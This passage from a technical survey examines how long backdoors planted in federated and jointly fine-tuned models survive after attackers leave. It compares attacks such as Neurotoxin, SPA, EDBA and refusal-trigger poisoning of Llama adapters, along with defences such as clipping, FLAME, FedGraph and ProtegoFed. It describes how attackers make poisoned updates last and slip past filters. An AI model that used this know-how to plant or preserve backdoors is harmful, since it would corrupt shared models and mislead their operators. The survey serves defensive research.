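With the first set, Neurotoxin lasted six times as long as the ordinary attack after 40 rounds and about four times as long after 100. With the third set, it went from lasting three times as long to lasting 9% longer. That set included phrases that are rare in the honest data, so honest training interfered less with the ordinary backdoor too.

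The task made an even bigger difference. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary backdoor lasted 116 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 279. On CIFAR-100, which has as many pictures but divides them into 100 classes, the figures were 943 and 1,723. Zhang and colleagues attribute the longer survival to each honest participant having fewer pictures relevant to the backdoor. On one set of handwritten digits, Neurotoxin's backdoor stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds, so they could not measure its lifespan. By 2022, simulations had therefore shown that even an ordinary attack could produce a very long-lasting backdoor.

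Liu and colleagues instead measured durability as the attack success rate (ASR) 120 rounds after the attack. Of their 100 participants, 14 were malicious, and each sent one scaled-up update trained on a different part of the full trigger. The remaining ASR was 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. An older attack that splits the trigger among four participants had a remaining ASR of 64.6%, 70.7% and 1.0% on the same datasets.

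Both attacks altered about the same total number of pixels, but the new attack spread them over 14 rounds and the old one over four. When Liu and colleagues spread the old attack over 14 rounds, with the same four participants, it lasted longer than before. So the new way of splitting the trigger explains only part of the improvement.

### Longer survival in recent attacks

*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack. SPA makes the model's internal representation of a triggered picture resemble its representation of normal pictures from the target class, whereas an ordinary attack trains the model to connect the trigger with a label. It also searches for a trigger that already pushes the current model toward the target class. In the durability test, three of the 100 participants were malicious, and the server could select them only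 between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. The run ended at round 3,000, so 900 rounds is roughly the length of the observation period, and the backdoor could last much longer.

Most older attacks faded quickly in the same test. The exception was A3FL, which lasted about as long as SPA. A3FL optimises its trigger against a model that is simultaneously being trained to ignore it.

Some of the survival of SPA's backdoor may come from a weakness that the trigger search found in the model, rather than one the attacker planted. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with one malicious participant, the ASR at the end of the attack window was 99.9% with the search and 68.1% without it, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary attack. A trigger that can fool a model nobody has attacked is partly an adversarial example, and ordinary training on clean pictures does not reliably remove the weaknesses that such examples exploit.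 Testing the optimised triggers on a clean model would show how much of the survival this explains.

*Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack that also kept an ASR above 90% after 900 rounds. Three of its four authors also worked on SPA, so this is not independent confirmation. The paper also covers several attackers who pursue different target labels without coordinating. With most older methods, the backdoors competed for the same weights, and only the dominant attacker's worked. Zhu and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran three ordinary attacks together, with final success rates of 0.3%, 7.4% and 87.9%. A backdoor can therefore be overwritten by another attacker as well as removed by honest training.

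Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, take nearly the opposite approach to SPA. Their attack, EDBA, searches for a trigger that makes the model's outputs on the same picture with and without the trigger as different as possible. They argue that this separates the backdoor from the main task, so honest updates affect it less. SPA seems closer to the theory's aligned backdoors, and EDBA to its orthogonal ones.

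In EDBA's durability test, malicious participants took part in the first 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, while the server ran FLAME, a defence that filters updates and adds noise. After the researchers removed the attackers, EDBA's ASR stayed stable for more than 1,000 rounds, while the ASR gradually declined for Neurotoxin and for BadNets, an older attack with a fixed pattern as its trigger. The researchers do not state the share of malicious participants in this test, but in their other tests it ranged from one in 200 to one in four.

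They found similar persistence in a text model that rates Yelp reviews. One malicious participant took part in every tenth round for 100 rounds, and its backdoor survived the rest of the training. These attacks started at the beginning of the run, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found to be a bad time for an attacker. A backdoor planted early can therefore last, at least when the attacker returns over many rounds.

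In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) simulated four agencies jointly training a detector of crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One malicious agency taught the model to treat incidents filmed in low light as normal. Its attack began at round 50 of 1,000, and it poisoned its updates either continuously or only occasionally ("sparse" poisoning). The peak attack success rate (ASR), averaged over several versions of the attack, was 77.1% with continuous poisoning and 56.7% with sparse poisoning. But in the version that changed the fewest weights, the sparse backdoor's ASR took 250 rounds after the attack to settle below 25%, compared with 53 for the continuous one. Across all versions, sparse backdoors took an average of 336 rounds.

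So a high ASR at the end of an attack does not guarantee that the backdoor will last. This seems to conflict with Neurotoxin's results, in which more rounds of attack produced more durable backdoors, but Zhang and colleagues varied how long the attack went on, while Kaur and colleagues varied how often the attacker poisoned its updates. Kaur and colleagues suggest that gradual poisoning embeds the backdoor in a way that resists dilution, though their results don't establish the mechanism. Their test was also small. They held out a fifth of 1,900 videos, half of which showed incidents, so they had fewer than 200 incident videos, and only those filmed in low light counted toward the ASR.

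### Thresholds, starting points and dips

In Zhang and colleagues' main test, lowering the threshold from 50% to zero extends the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 11 rounds to 24 and Neurotoxin's from 67 to more than 170. Both lifespans more than double, but Neurotoxin lasts six or seven times as long as the ordinary backdoor at either threshold.

The choice of threshold can determine whether one attack appears to outlast another. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a successor to Neurotoxin that confines the backdoor to certain layers. The experiment used a similar Reddit predictor, with one malicious participant among the ten in each of 100 rounds. When the server added a little noise to the model, SDBA and Neurotoxin both had a lifespan of 25 rounds at a 50% threshold. At 30%, SDBA lasted 113 rounds and Neurotoxin 63. At 3%, they lasted 218 and 133.

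The threshold could reverse the ranking in the surveillance experiment. The sparse backdoors peaked at 56.7% on average, so many of them can't have spent long above 50%, even if they faded slowly. A 50% threshold means very little on tasks with two labels, because random guessing would reach it. For those tasks, Zhang and colleagues give a threshold of 75% in their appendix text but 60% in some of the appendix tables.

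Papers also disagree about when to start counting. Zhang and colleagues count from the first round without the attacker. Choe and colleagues give a formula that starts at the first round of the attack, but they describe their lifespans of 36 rounds for an ordinary attack, 118 for Neurotoxin and 166 for SDBA as time after the attack ended. Their description is probably right, because the attack lasted 100 rounds and the formula would mean that the ordinary backdoor vanished after 36, while the attacker was still reinforcing it.

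A single number also doesn't show how the ASR changes from round to round. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifier, the ASR dropped soon after the attack and then rose again, although the attacker had left. They explain that the attacker trained at a low learning rate to stay close to the current shared model, and that most models near the attacker's don't contain the backdoor. Honest participants took larger steps, which first moved the shared model away from the backdoor, but further training often led it back to a model with the backdoor.

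Their word predictor showed no such dip. About 94% of its weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Participants changed only the embeddings of words in their own data, so the weights for a rare trigger barely changed.

Counting rounds until the ASR first drops below the threshold would give the image backdoor a very short lifespan. Kaur and colleagues avoid this by counting until the ASR falls below the threshold and stays there. Liu and colleagues instead measure the ASR after exactly 120 rounds, which requires no threshold but can't distinguish a backdoor that has stabilised from one that is about to vanish.

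### A round is not a fixed amount of training

Round counts are hard to compare across papers because the amount of training in a round varies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 100 participants, ten per round, and each participant made two passes over its data. But Zhu and colleagues gave honest participants a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate Bagdasaryan and colleagues used. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' server moved the shared model only a tenth of the way toward the participants' average, while standard federated averaging moves it all the way. These differences may roughly cancel out, but the number of rounds doesn't show whether they do. Wang and colleagues list twelve passes over the data per round. How far the weights have moved since the attacker left would be a better unit for comparing experiments, because it is closer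 to what, in theory, erodes a backdoor.

The number of participants per round also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Zhang and colleagues repeated one of their Reddit tests with 100 participants per round instead of ten, still with one attacker. After 150 rounds of attack, the ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 154. With ten participants per round, they had lasted 108 and 173 rounds after only 100 rounds of attack. The larger group diluted each poisoned update more, and the longer attack did not make up for the dilution.

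Researchers usually describe differences between participants' data by how unevenly the classes are spread. Zhu and colleagues varied this unevenness widely, and SPA's attack success rate stayed above 99% on all three of their image tasks. Liu and colleagues also found little effect, except in their most uneven setting, where both the backdoor and the model's ordinary accuracy suffered. Whether honest participants have data that conflict with the backdoor seems to matter more for how long it lasts. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' simulation, only the attacker had pictures with the trigger feature, and they note that the backdoor fades faster if honest participants have similar pictures. Many real triggers would probably also appear in honest participants' data.

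### Weak baselines

Most of the evidence that backdoors fade quickly comes from papers that propose a more durable attack. These papers use the ordinary attack as a baseline, and the new method looks better if the baseline fades fast. The researchers therefore have little incentive to tune the baseline as carefully as they tune their own method.

Neurotoxin's measured lifespan seems to depend on who runs the test. After 100 rounds of attack, its backdoor lasted 235 rounds at the 50% threshold in Zhang and colleagues' test with the first set of triggers. It lasted 61 rounds in Choe and colleagues' test, which used the same number of attack rounds, similar triggers, a similar model and a server that also limited the size of updates. Differences in the details of the tests may explain the gap, and nothing suggests that Choe and colleagues weakened Neurotoxin on purpose. But the attack is sensitive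 to tuning. In one of Zhang and colleagues' own tests, changing a single setting cut the backdoor's lifespan from 197 rounds to 6.

Other comparisons have similar problems. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison of attacks, BadNets had an ASR of only 9.4% even with no defence, so it is a poor baseline for simple attacks. Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with one malicious participant and no defence included three older attacks designed for durability. Two of them, Neurotoxin and Chameleon (Dai and Li), ended the run with a lower ASR than the ordinary attack, while A3FL ended with a higher one.

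Poor tuning makes the older attacks look less durable than they are, so the long lifespans are a better guide than the short ones to what a competent attacker could achieve. Backdoors often fade under honest training, but a server operator can't rely on that, and waiting 100 rounds after a suspected attack would not be safe.

### From small text models to larger ones

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 120 million weights. An ordinary backdoor was much harder to erase from GPT-2 than from the LSTM, and Neurotoxin added little durability. Choe and colleagues later attacked GPT-2 for only 30 rounds and, at a 50% threshold, found lifespans of 355 rounds for an ordinary attack, 391 for Neurotoxin and 565 for SDBA.

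Both groups think the model's size explains the difference. This is plausible, but GPT-2 also has a different architecture from the LSTM, and in Choe and colleagues' experiments GPT-2 was pretrained while the LSTM started from scratch. Zhang and colleagues began attacking GPT-2 at round 0 and the LSTM at round 2,000. If planting a backdoor early makes it less durable, its long survival in GPT-2 is more surprising. However, a pretrained model has already learned the common patterns of language, so its first federated round may resemble a late round for a model trained from scratch.

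GPT-2 is more than fifty times smaller than the seven-billion-parameter models that participants now fine-tune with adapters, and two models are too few to establish a trend with size. The honest participants also kept training the model on the task it was already learning and didn't teach it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, so we can't use the lifespans to predict what safety training would do to a backdoor.

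## Joint fine-tuning of language models: spread and survival of backdoors

When participants fine-tune a large model together through LoRA adapters, most of its weights stay frozen and participants can change only the adapters. This could make a backdoor harder for an attacker to plant, but also harder for honest participants to remove later. An experiment that tracked joint adapter training long after the attackers had left found both effects, though in image classifiers. The experiments with language models of seven or eight billion weights kept the attacker or the poisoned data in place until the final measurement, so they show how a backdoor enters a model and spreads, but not how long it lasts.

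### Adapter rank and lifespan

Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, simulated 100 participants fine-tuning a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same kind of layers as a language model. The model learned to recognise types of land use in satellite photographs. The server picked ten participants in each of 1,500 rounds and limited the size of their updates. Five participants were malicious. The researchers removed them after a fixed number of rounds and kept measuring the attack success rate (ASR), so the experiment tests persistence.

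They compared training all 86 million of the model's weights with training adapters of rank 32, 8 or 2. The rank-2 adapter has about 81,000 weights, a tenth of a percent of the model. They tested four attacks in each setup: a plain attack with a fixed trigger, Neurotoxin, A3FL, and DBA, an older attack that splits the trigger among participants.

At first, the attackers stayed for 30 rounds, and low rank seemed to protect the model. The plain attack ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2. Backdoors also faded sooner at lower ranks. A3FL's ASR stayed above 60% until round 400 at rank 32, but only until round 90 at rank 8.

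Vuillod and colleagues then showed that this comparison was misleading because the attackers had left before the backdoor was fully planted. The model learned the honest task first, and the ASR began to rise only around round 15. When the attackers stayed longer, the plain attack reached 95% after 30 rounds at rank 32 and after 53 rounds at rank 2. Even a small shortfall in the ASR when the attackers left greatly shortened the backdoor's survival. In the version that trained all weights, a 40-round attack ended at 93.5% and a 100-round attack at 99.8%, and the backdoor lasted more than three times as long after the longer attack.

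The researchers extended the attack to 200 rounds to give every version time to learn the backdoor fully, and this reversed the order of the versions. The reported lifespans count from the start of the run, so the last column of the table subtracts the 200 rounds in which the attackers were still present.

| Plain attack | Rounds to reach 95% ASR | Last round above 60% ASR | Rounds survived after the attack |
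|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 29 | 330 | 130 |
| Rank 32 | 30 | 767 | 567 |
| Rank 8 | 32 | 960 | 760 |
| Rank 2 | 53 | over 1,500 | over 1,300 |

The order was the same on a set of traffic signs, where the backdoor lasted until round 365 with all weights trained and until round 986 at rank 2. On CIFAR-10, the reported lifespans are 90 rounds with all weights trained and 200, 203 and 230 rounds at ranks 32, 8 and 2. These results are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the counts include the 200 rounds of attack. A lifespan of 90 makes little sense if they do. If the other three counts include those rounds, the backdoors lasted at most 30 rounds after the attackers left.

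Rank also made almost no difference with two attackers instead of five. The backdoor lasted until round 577 at rank 32 and round 589 at rank 2. With so few attackers, the rank-2 model reached 95% only at round 186, so the attack had little time left to strengthen the backdoor. Doubling the share of poisoned data shortened the rank-2 lifespan from over 1,500 rounds to 1,166, and doubling it again brought it back above 1,500. This looks like random variation of several hundred rounds, so the exact lifespans are somewhat uncertain.

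The length of the attack also changed which method seemed most durable. A3FL lasted longest in the fully trained model after a 30-round attack, but not after a 200-round attack. Vuillod and colleagues conclude that its apparent durability came from planting the backdoor quickly. At rank 2, Neurotoxin and DBA did worse than the plain attack. Some rankings in earlier simulations may therefore reflect the length of the attack.

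### Why a backdoor that is harder to plant can last longer

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) trained BERT-large, an older language model, in one place on poisoned data, using LoRA adapters with ranks from 4 to 512. Models with higher ranks were less resistant to backdoors, and training all the weights gave less resistance than using LoRA. The experiments included no clean training after the attack, so they did not measure how long the backdoors would have lasted.

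These results are compatible with the lifespans that Vuillod and colleagues measured if low-rank models change more slowly. The attacker would then need more rounds to plant the backdoor, and honest participants would need more rounds to overwrite it.

The order can reverse in the single-weight model of forgetting. Suppose each round of the attack moves a weight toward the attacker's value by 6% of the remaining distance in a fast model and 1% in a slow one. Honest training later moves it back at the same rates, and the backdoor works while more than a quarter of the full shift remains. After 30 rounds of attack, the weight has shifted by 84% in the fast model, where the backdoor survives 19 rounds of honest training, and by 26% in the slow one, where it survives 4. After 200 rounds of attack, the weight has shifted by nearly 100% in the fast model, where the backdoor survives 22 rounds,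 and by 87% in the slow one, where it survives 123.

Vuillod and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. Late in training, the rank-2 model's weights varied about 50 times less over 50 rounds than those of the fully trained model. A thousand rounds after the attack, the rank-2 model still represented triggered pictures much like pictures of the target class, while the fully trained model again represented them like pictures of their true classes. The backdoor survived for less time when adapters were added to more parts of each layer, which increased the number of trainable weights sixfold.

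Whether a high or a low rank is safer depends on how long the attacker stays, which an operator can't know in advance. Vuillod and colleagues suggest keeping the rank low and resetting a different 1% of the adapter's rows and columns to their starting values every five rounds. Honest participants then have to retrain those parts. In the rank-2 model, this erased the backdoor within a few hundred rounds and changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

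### Spread between honest nodes

Biswas and colleagues studied how a backdoor spreads during joint fine-tuning without a server. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B with 16 nodes, each of which exchanged rank-8 adapters with three neighbours for 24 rounds. One attacking node trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the trigger. It ignored the adapters it received, so the honest nodes' training never diluted the backdoor in its own copy.

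With Llama on one of the two datasets, the most affected honest node looked normal for about twelve rounds. Its attack success rate (ASR) then climbed steeply, reaching an average of 78% over three runs by the last round. The honest nodes had never trained on a poisoned example. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, the attacker's three neighbours finished with an average ASR between 48% and 63%. Individual runs varied a lot, and in the three Llama runs on that dataset the worst node finished at 40%, 70% and 85%.

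Each honest node gives equal weight to its own adapter and the three it receives. Clean training may undo part of the backdoor, but the attacker adds to it in every round, and the honest nodes pass what remains to one another.

If honest training did not undo any of the attacker's change, a neighbour would have a quarter of it after one round and at least 31% after two. Eventually every node would have all of it, because the attacker is the only node that never moves toward the others.

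The initial delay may be a threshold effect, in which the change builds up in the weights before it is large enough to alter the model's answers. Vuillod and colleagues also saw about 15 rounds with no rise in ASR, although their attackers were active from the beginning. A test of the honest nodes at round ten would probably have missed the backdoor.

The attacker took part in all 24 rounds, and the final ASR is an average over the last three, so the experiment measures planting and spread but not what would happen if the attacker left. Averaging among the remaining nodes would spread the backdoor evenly without removing it. For example, if the three neighbours each held 60% of the attacker's change and the other twelve honest nodes each held 10%, averaging would leave every node with roughly 20%. That might be too little to trigger refusals, but only further training could remove what was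 left.

Biswas and colleagues propose a defence, CHORUS, in which nodes prompt each adapter they receive, look for signs of a memorised refusal and pool their findings before deciding whether to average the adapter in. CHORUS lowered the attack success rate on the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2%, while rejecting at most 4.7% of honest adapters.

### Poisoned data without a malicious participant

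A backdoor can also enter joint training when every participant is honest, because some of them may use public or crowd-sourced data that an outsider has poisoned. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested this with ten participants who trained rank-4 adapters for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on trivia questions for 100 rounds. When 10% of the training examples, scattered across the participants, were poisoned, the ASR was between 93% and 99.5%. With 2% it was still above 70%.

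Averaging offers little protection here because the poisoned examples push many adapters in the same direction. With the poisoned share fixed at 10%, the attack success rate was below 1% when one participant had poisoned data and above 60% when four did.

If that share refers to each affected participant's own data, four affected participants amount to 4% of all examples. The attack would then be no more effective than spreading half as many poisoned examples across all participants. The number of participants affected may therefore matter more than the total number of poisoned examples. It also matters for defences that reject unusual updates. Two such filters kept the ASR near zero while fewer than half the participants were affected, but failed once most were, because the poisoned updates were no longer unusual.

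Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly the combined update pointed in the backdoor's direction. This signal rose quickly and then declined. It declined because the poisoned examples barely change the weights once the model has learned the planted response, not because the model was losing the backdoor.

The poisoned data stayed in use throughout the run, so this is another test of planting a backdoor. The outsider who wrote the poisoned examples never took part in the training, but honest participants could keep reinforcing the backdoor until they cleaned their data.

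### Backdoors in the frozen weights

The frozen model that everyone starts from may already contain a backdoor. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, examined this case with a single owner instead of a group. They took backdoored versions of BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA with an ASR above 95% and fine-tuned them on clean data to judge film reviews, product reviews or the grammar of sentences. The attacker had no role in this fine-tuning, so the remaining ASR measures persistence.

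After LoRA training, the ASR was between 84% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. After full fine-tuning, it ranged from 9% to 100%. Luong and Chen took both sets of results from a 2024 paper. Full fine-tuning helped in many cases, but not reliably. It removed most of the backdoor in several film-review tests, but the ASR never fell below 98% on the grammar task.

Since the owner doesn't know the trigger, Luong and Chen argue, clean training has to strengthen the correct answer until it outweighs the backdoor even when the trigger is present. They analyse this for a linear classifier with weights $W_{pre}+s\,\Delta W$, where $W_{pre}$ contains the backdoor, $\Delta W$ is the LoRA update and $s$ is a scaling factor. The correct answer wins on a triggered input if

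$$s>\frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{cl}-\rho_{tr}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

Here $\sigma_{pre}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest factors by which the original weights and the update can stretch an input. The backdoor's push toward the wrong label, $\rho_{bd}$, is measured as a fraction of the largest push the original weights could give. The update's push toward the right label on clean input, $\rho_{cl}$, is measured on a similar scale, and $\rho_{tr}$ is an upper limit on how much the trigger can weaken it. The formula requires $\rho_{cl}$ to be larger than $\rho_{tr}$.

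Suppose that the update can stretch an input only a twentieth as much as the original weights can, that $\rho_{bd}$ is 0.5 and that $\rho_{cl}-\rho_{tr}$ is 0.25. The scaling factor then has to exceed 40, whereas in Luong and Chen's LoRA settings it was 1 or 2. They found that the updates were much weaker than the original weights in every layer they compared. When they scaled up a finished LLaMA adapter, the ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. But very strong scaling also reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

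The proof first assumes that the backdoor's push is at least $\rho_{bd}$, then mistakenly treats the same number as an upper limit. Replacing $\rho_{bd}$ with 1, the largest possible value, repairs the proof but raises the threshold. Passing the threshold guarantees that the correct answer wins, but the backdoor may also fail below it.

Luong and Chen also suggest that LoRA learns little because the models already perform fairly well on the new task. BERT, for example, scored 86% on product reviews before any fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one test LoRA raised LLaMA's score on film reviews from 51%, about the level of guessing, to 96%, and the ASR was still 100%.

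They argue that low rank is not the main problem, and results from their modified version of LoRA offer some support. It increases the adapter's contribution, discourages overlap with the original weights and scales up the finished update. With LLaMA on film reviews, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 2.3% for one trigger, but the ASR was still 60% and 75% in two of the grammar tests. They varied the rank only in their modified method, so they did not directly test how much rank matters in ordinary LoRA.

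These results suggest that in joint fine-tuning, honest participants who train only an adapter will often leave a backdoor in the frozen model intact. Discarding the adapter would not remove the backdoor either. The same problem could arise if a group merged a backdoored adapter into the main weights and then trained a new one, although Luong and Chen did not test this.

### How much evidence concerns persistence

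Of these experiments, only those by Vuillod and colleagues and by Luong and Chen include clean training after the attack ends. Vuillod and colleagues used jointly trained image models, and Luong and Chen used language models with a single owner. *LoRATK* reports that a backdoored adapter kept its hidden behaviour when merged with adapters for other tasks. This shows that a backdoor can survive averaging, but no training followed the merge.

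Choe and colleagues measured how long backdoors lasted in a jointly trained language model after the attacker left, but they used GPT-2, a much smaller model. Ersoy and colleagues applied safety training after an attack on joint fine-tuning, but their participants held separate stages of the model instead of exchanging adapters. None of these studies measured how long a backdoor lasts in a jointly trained adapter for a language model with billions of weights once the attacker has left.

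In practice, such a backdoor may need to survive only a few rounds before training ends. Biswas and colleagues stopped after 24 rounds because the models had converged. On one of their datasets, each node took 25 training steps per round, so if an attacker left after round 18, each honest node would have only 150 steps to remove the backdoor. If backdoors in language-model adapters fade as slowly as those in the satellite-image models, most would still be there when training ended.

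## Defences during aggregation and what they do to persistence

Server operators can try to keep a backdoor out of the shared model, make it fade faster once it is in, or remove it after the attacker has left. Most published defences are designed to keep it out. Researchers usually switch them on before the attack starts and report the attack success rate (ASR) at the end, so only a few results show how a defence affects a backdoor's lifespan.

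### Clipping and noise

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor in a single round has to scale up its update so that it survives the averaging. Norm clipping prevents this. The server sets a maximum length $M$ and shrinks any longer update $\Delta$ to that length, without changing its direction:

$$\Delta\;\to\;\frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\;\lVert\Delta\rVert/M)}$$

Suppose the server averages updates from ten participants in each round, and the backdoor works once the shared model has moved a distance of 1 in the attacker's direction. Without clipping, the attacker sends an update of length 10 and succeeds immediately. If the server clips updates to length $M=2$, the attacker's update moves the shared model by 0.2. If honest training undoes 6% of the shift per round, an attacker who takes part in every round needs six rounds. One who takes part in every tenth round never succeeds, because the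 shift peaks at about 0.43. But if honest training undoes only 1% per round, the same attacker succeeds on the seventh attempt. Clipping limits how fast a backdoor grows, so it protects a model better when honest training erases backdoors quickly.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping on a classifier of handwritten digits, with one attacker among 30 participants in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack while barely reducing accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but weakened the attack when the server also added a little random noise to the weights. The honest participants had correctly labelled examples of the digits that the attacker targeted, which probably made the backdoor easier to overwrite.

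Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, found that their attack still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round, because fifty clipped updates in the same direction add up. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues similarly found that more noise lowered both the attack success rate and ordinary accuracy.

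Zhang and colleagues, who developed Neurotoxin, used clipping in all their experiments, at the tightest limit that did not harm training, and some of their backdoors still lasted more than 100 rounds. Adding noise cut the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor from 17 rounds to 13 and that of a Neurotoxin backdoor from 70 to 41. They also had the server apply only the largest changes in the combined update, which are the ones Neurotoxin avoids, and this weakened the attack but did not stop it.

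### Robust averaging and FLAME

Another approach replaces the average with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median of the participants' values for each weight. Suppose six honest participants want to change a weight by −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and four attackers each send 10. The average is 4 and the median is 2.5. If the attackers send 1,000 instead, the average rises to 400 but the median stays at 2.5. The median makes scaling pointless, but four attackers who return in every round can still push the weight in their direction each time.

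*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) compared nine robust aggregation methods on image classifiers, with four attackers among the ten participants in a round. Eight of the nine reduced the ASR from at least 80% to 11% or less when each attacker took part only once, but most left it above 60% when the attackers took part in every round. Krum, which favours updates that lie close to their neighbours, did best against these repeated attacks. It kept the ASR at or below 20%, but the model's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78% to 40%.

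Their own defence, FLIP, uses honest participants' training to erase the backdoor. Each participant searches the current shared model for small patterns that would change its answers, adds them to its own pictures, and trains on the altered pictures with the correct labels. In the gradient theory, this turns the honest participants' gradient against the backdoor. With attackers in every round, the attack success rate fell to between 2% and 23%, and accuracy dropped by two to seven percentage points. Part of the improvement came from discarding the model's low-confidence predictions. The attacks began on a clean, fully trained model, and the researchers did not measure how long the backdoor lasted. The method would also be much harder to apply to text, where the number of possible triggers is enormous.

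*FLAME* (2021) combines filtering, clipping and noise. The server groups updates by direction and rejects those outside the main group. It then clips the remaining updates to a limit that adapts during training, because honest updates get shorter as the model converges. Finally, it adds noise to remove what is left of the backdoor. How long a backdoor lasts under FLAME depends on the attack. In the EDBA durability test, which ran under FLAME, backdoors from older attacks faded but EDBA's did not.

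### Defences for language models in 2026

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested FLAME on language models with about seven billion weights that were fine-tuned jointly. Ten participants exchanged LoRA adapters, and up to four of them were malicious from the first round. In the test of detection accuracy, FLAME caught only 16% of the poisoned updates and rejected about half of the honest ones. With four attackers and six honest participants, these rates would raise the attackers' share of the average from 40% to about 53%, so the filter can make an attack stronger.

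Chen and colleagues think such filters fail because honest participants have different data, so their updates point in many directions. FedGraph is designed to exploit the greater similarity among attackers' updates, which comes from their shared goal. The server links every pair of participants whose updates point in nearly the same direction, then describes each participant by its position in the resulting network, for example by how many links it has. It rejects participants whose positions differ from those of the majority. In the same detection test, FedGraph caught 95.5% of poisoned updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones.

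When the planted behaviour in LLaMA2 was an insulting reply, FedGraph reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 44–92%, depending on the trigger, to zero. When it was a refusal, the ASR fell from 40–91% to 0–18%. When it was a wrong label for a film review, the ASR was still 29–50% with the defence. But the defended models mislabelled reviews about as often without the trigger, so this reflects poor classification more than a surviving backdoor.

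The models also produced poor text. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, was over 250,000 without a defence and 353 with FedGraph. A usable model has a far lower perplexity, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to a successful fine-tuning run.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses poisoned data that honest participants have collected by accident. Before the first round, each participant computes the gradient that each of its training examples would produce in one part of the adapter. It converts the gradients into frequencies, where poisoned examples tend to stand out, and groups similar examples. The server combines the centres of the participants' largest groups into a common reference point, and each participant keeps only the examples that fall into the same group as this point. This lets even a participant with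 mostly poisoned data identify the clean part.

The main tests had 25 participants, each with 10% of its data poisoned. ProtegoFed reduced the ASR to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, while Krum, the median and a trimmed average each left it above 90% in at least 12 of them. Averaging rules can't help much when every participant's update contains some of the backdoor. Malicious participants can skip the cleaning. When 40% of participants were malicious, ProtegoFed alone left an ASR of 40%, and adding a filter on the updates brought it to zero.

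Tao, Tian and colleagues (*Safe-FedLLM*, 2026) train a simple classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples to recognise malicious adapter updates. The server gives suspicious participants less weight. The attackers in their experiments trained on harmful answers without a trigger, so the results are safety scores rather than an ASR, and they do not show whether the probe would recognise a backdoor hidden among mostly clean examples. On one pair of datasets, with 30% of participants malicious, 52% of Llama3.1-8B's responses to harmful requests passed a rule-based safety check without the defence and between 84% and 92% passed with it, compared with 91% when every participant was honest.

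The probe also became less accurate as training changed the shared model. Two of the three versions therefore stop updating the participants' trust scores after round 20, so a participant that turns malicious later keeps its good score. In the third version, each participant trains a second adapter, separate from the shared model, so that the updates the probe checks remain similar to those it was trained on. This doubles the number of trained weights.

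| Defence | Models | Malicious participants | Without defence | With defence | Tested on a model that already had a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGraph | Three with about 7 billion weights | Up to 40% | ASR 40–91% (refusals, LLaMA2) | ASR 0–18% | No |
| ProtegoFed | Nine, from 1 to 70 billion weights | None, but 10% of data poisoned | ASR 78–99% | ASR 0% | No |
| Safe-FedLLM | Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 20–50% | 52% of responses safe (Llama, 30% malicious) | 84–92% safe | No |

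A backdoor already in the model could cause different problems for each defence. FedGraph compares new updates with the current shared model, so it could stop attackers from reinforcing the backdoor but would not remove it. ProtegoFed might miss poisoned examples, because a model that has already learned the planted response produces only small gradients on them. Safe-FedLLM's probe might misclassify updates to a model that differs from the one the probe was trained on. CHORUS, the defence for training without a server, also works by rejecting adapters before they spread.

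### Removing a backdoor after the attack

The simplest remedy is to continue training with only trusted participants. Zhang and colleagues say that a few passes of such retraining erase older backdoors. The lifespan experiments show roughly what this defence can achieve, because everyone who trains after the attacker leaves is honest. Trusted participants keep out new poison, but their data lack the trigger, as other honest participants' data do, so there is no reason to expect them to erase the backdoor faster. They could do better by training against suspected triggers, as in FLIP.

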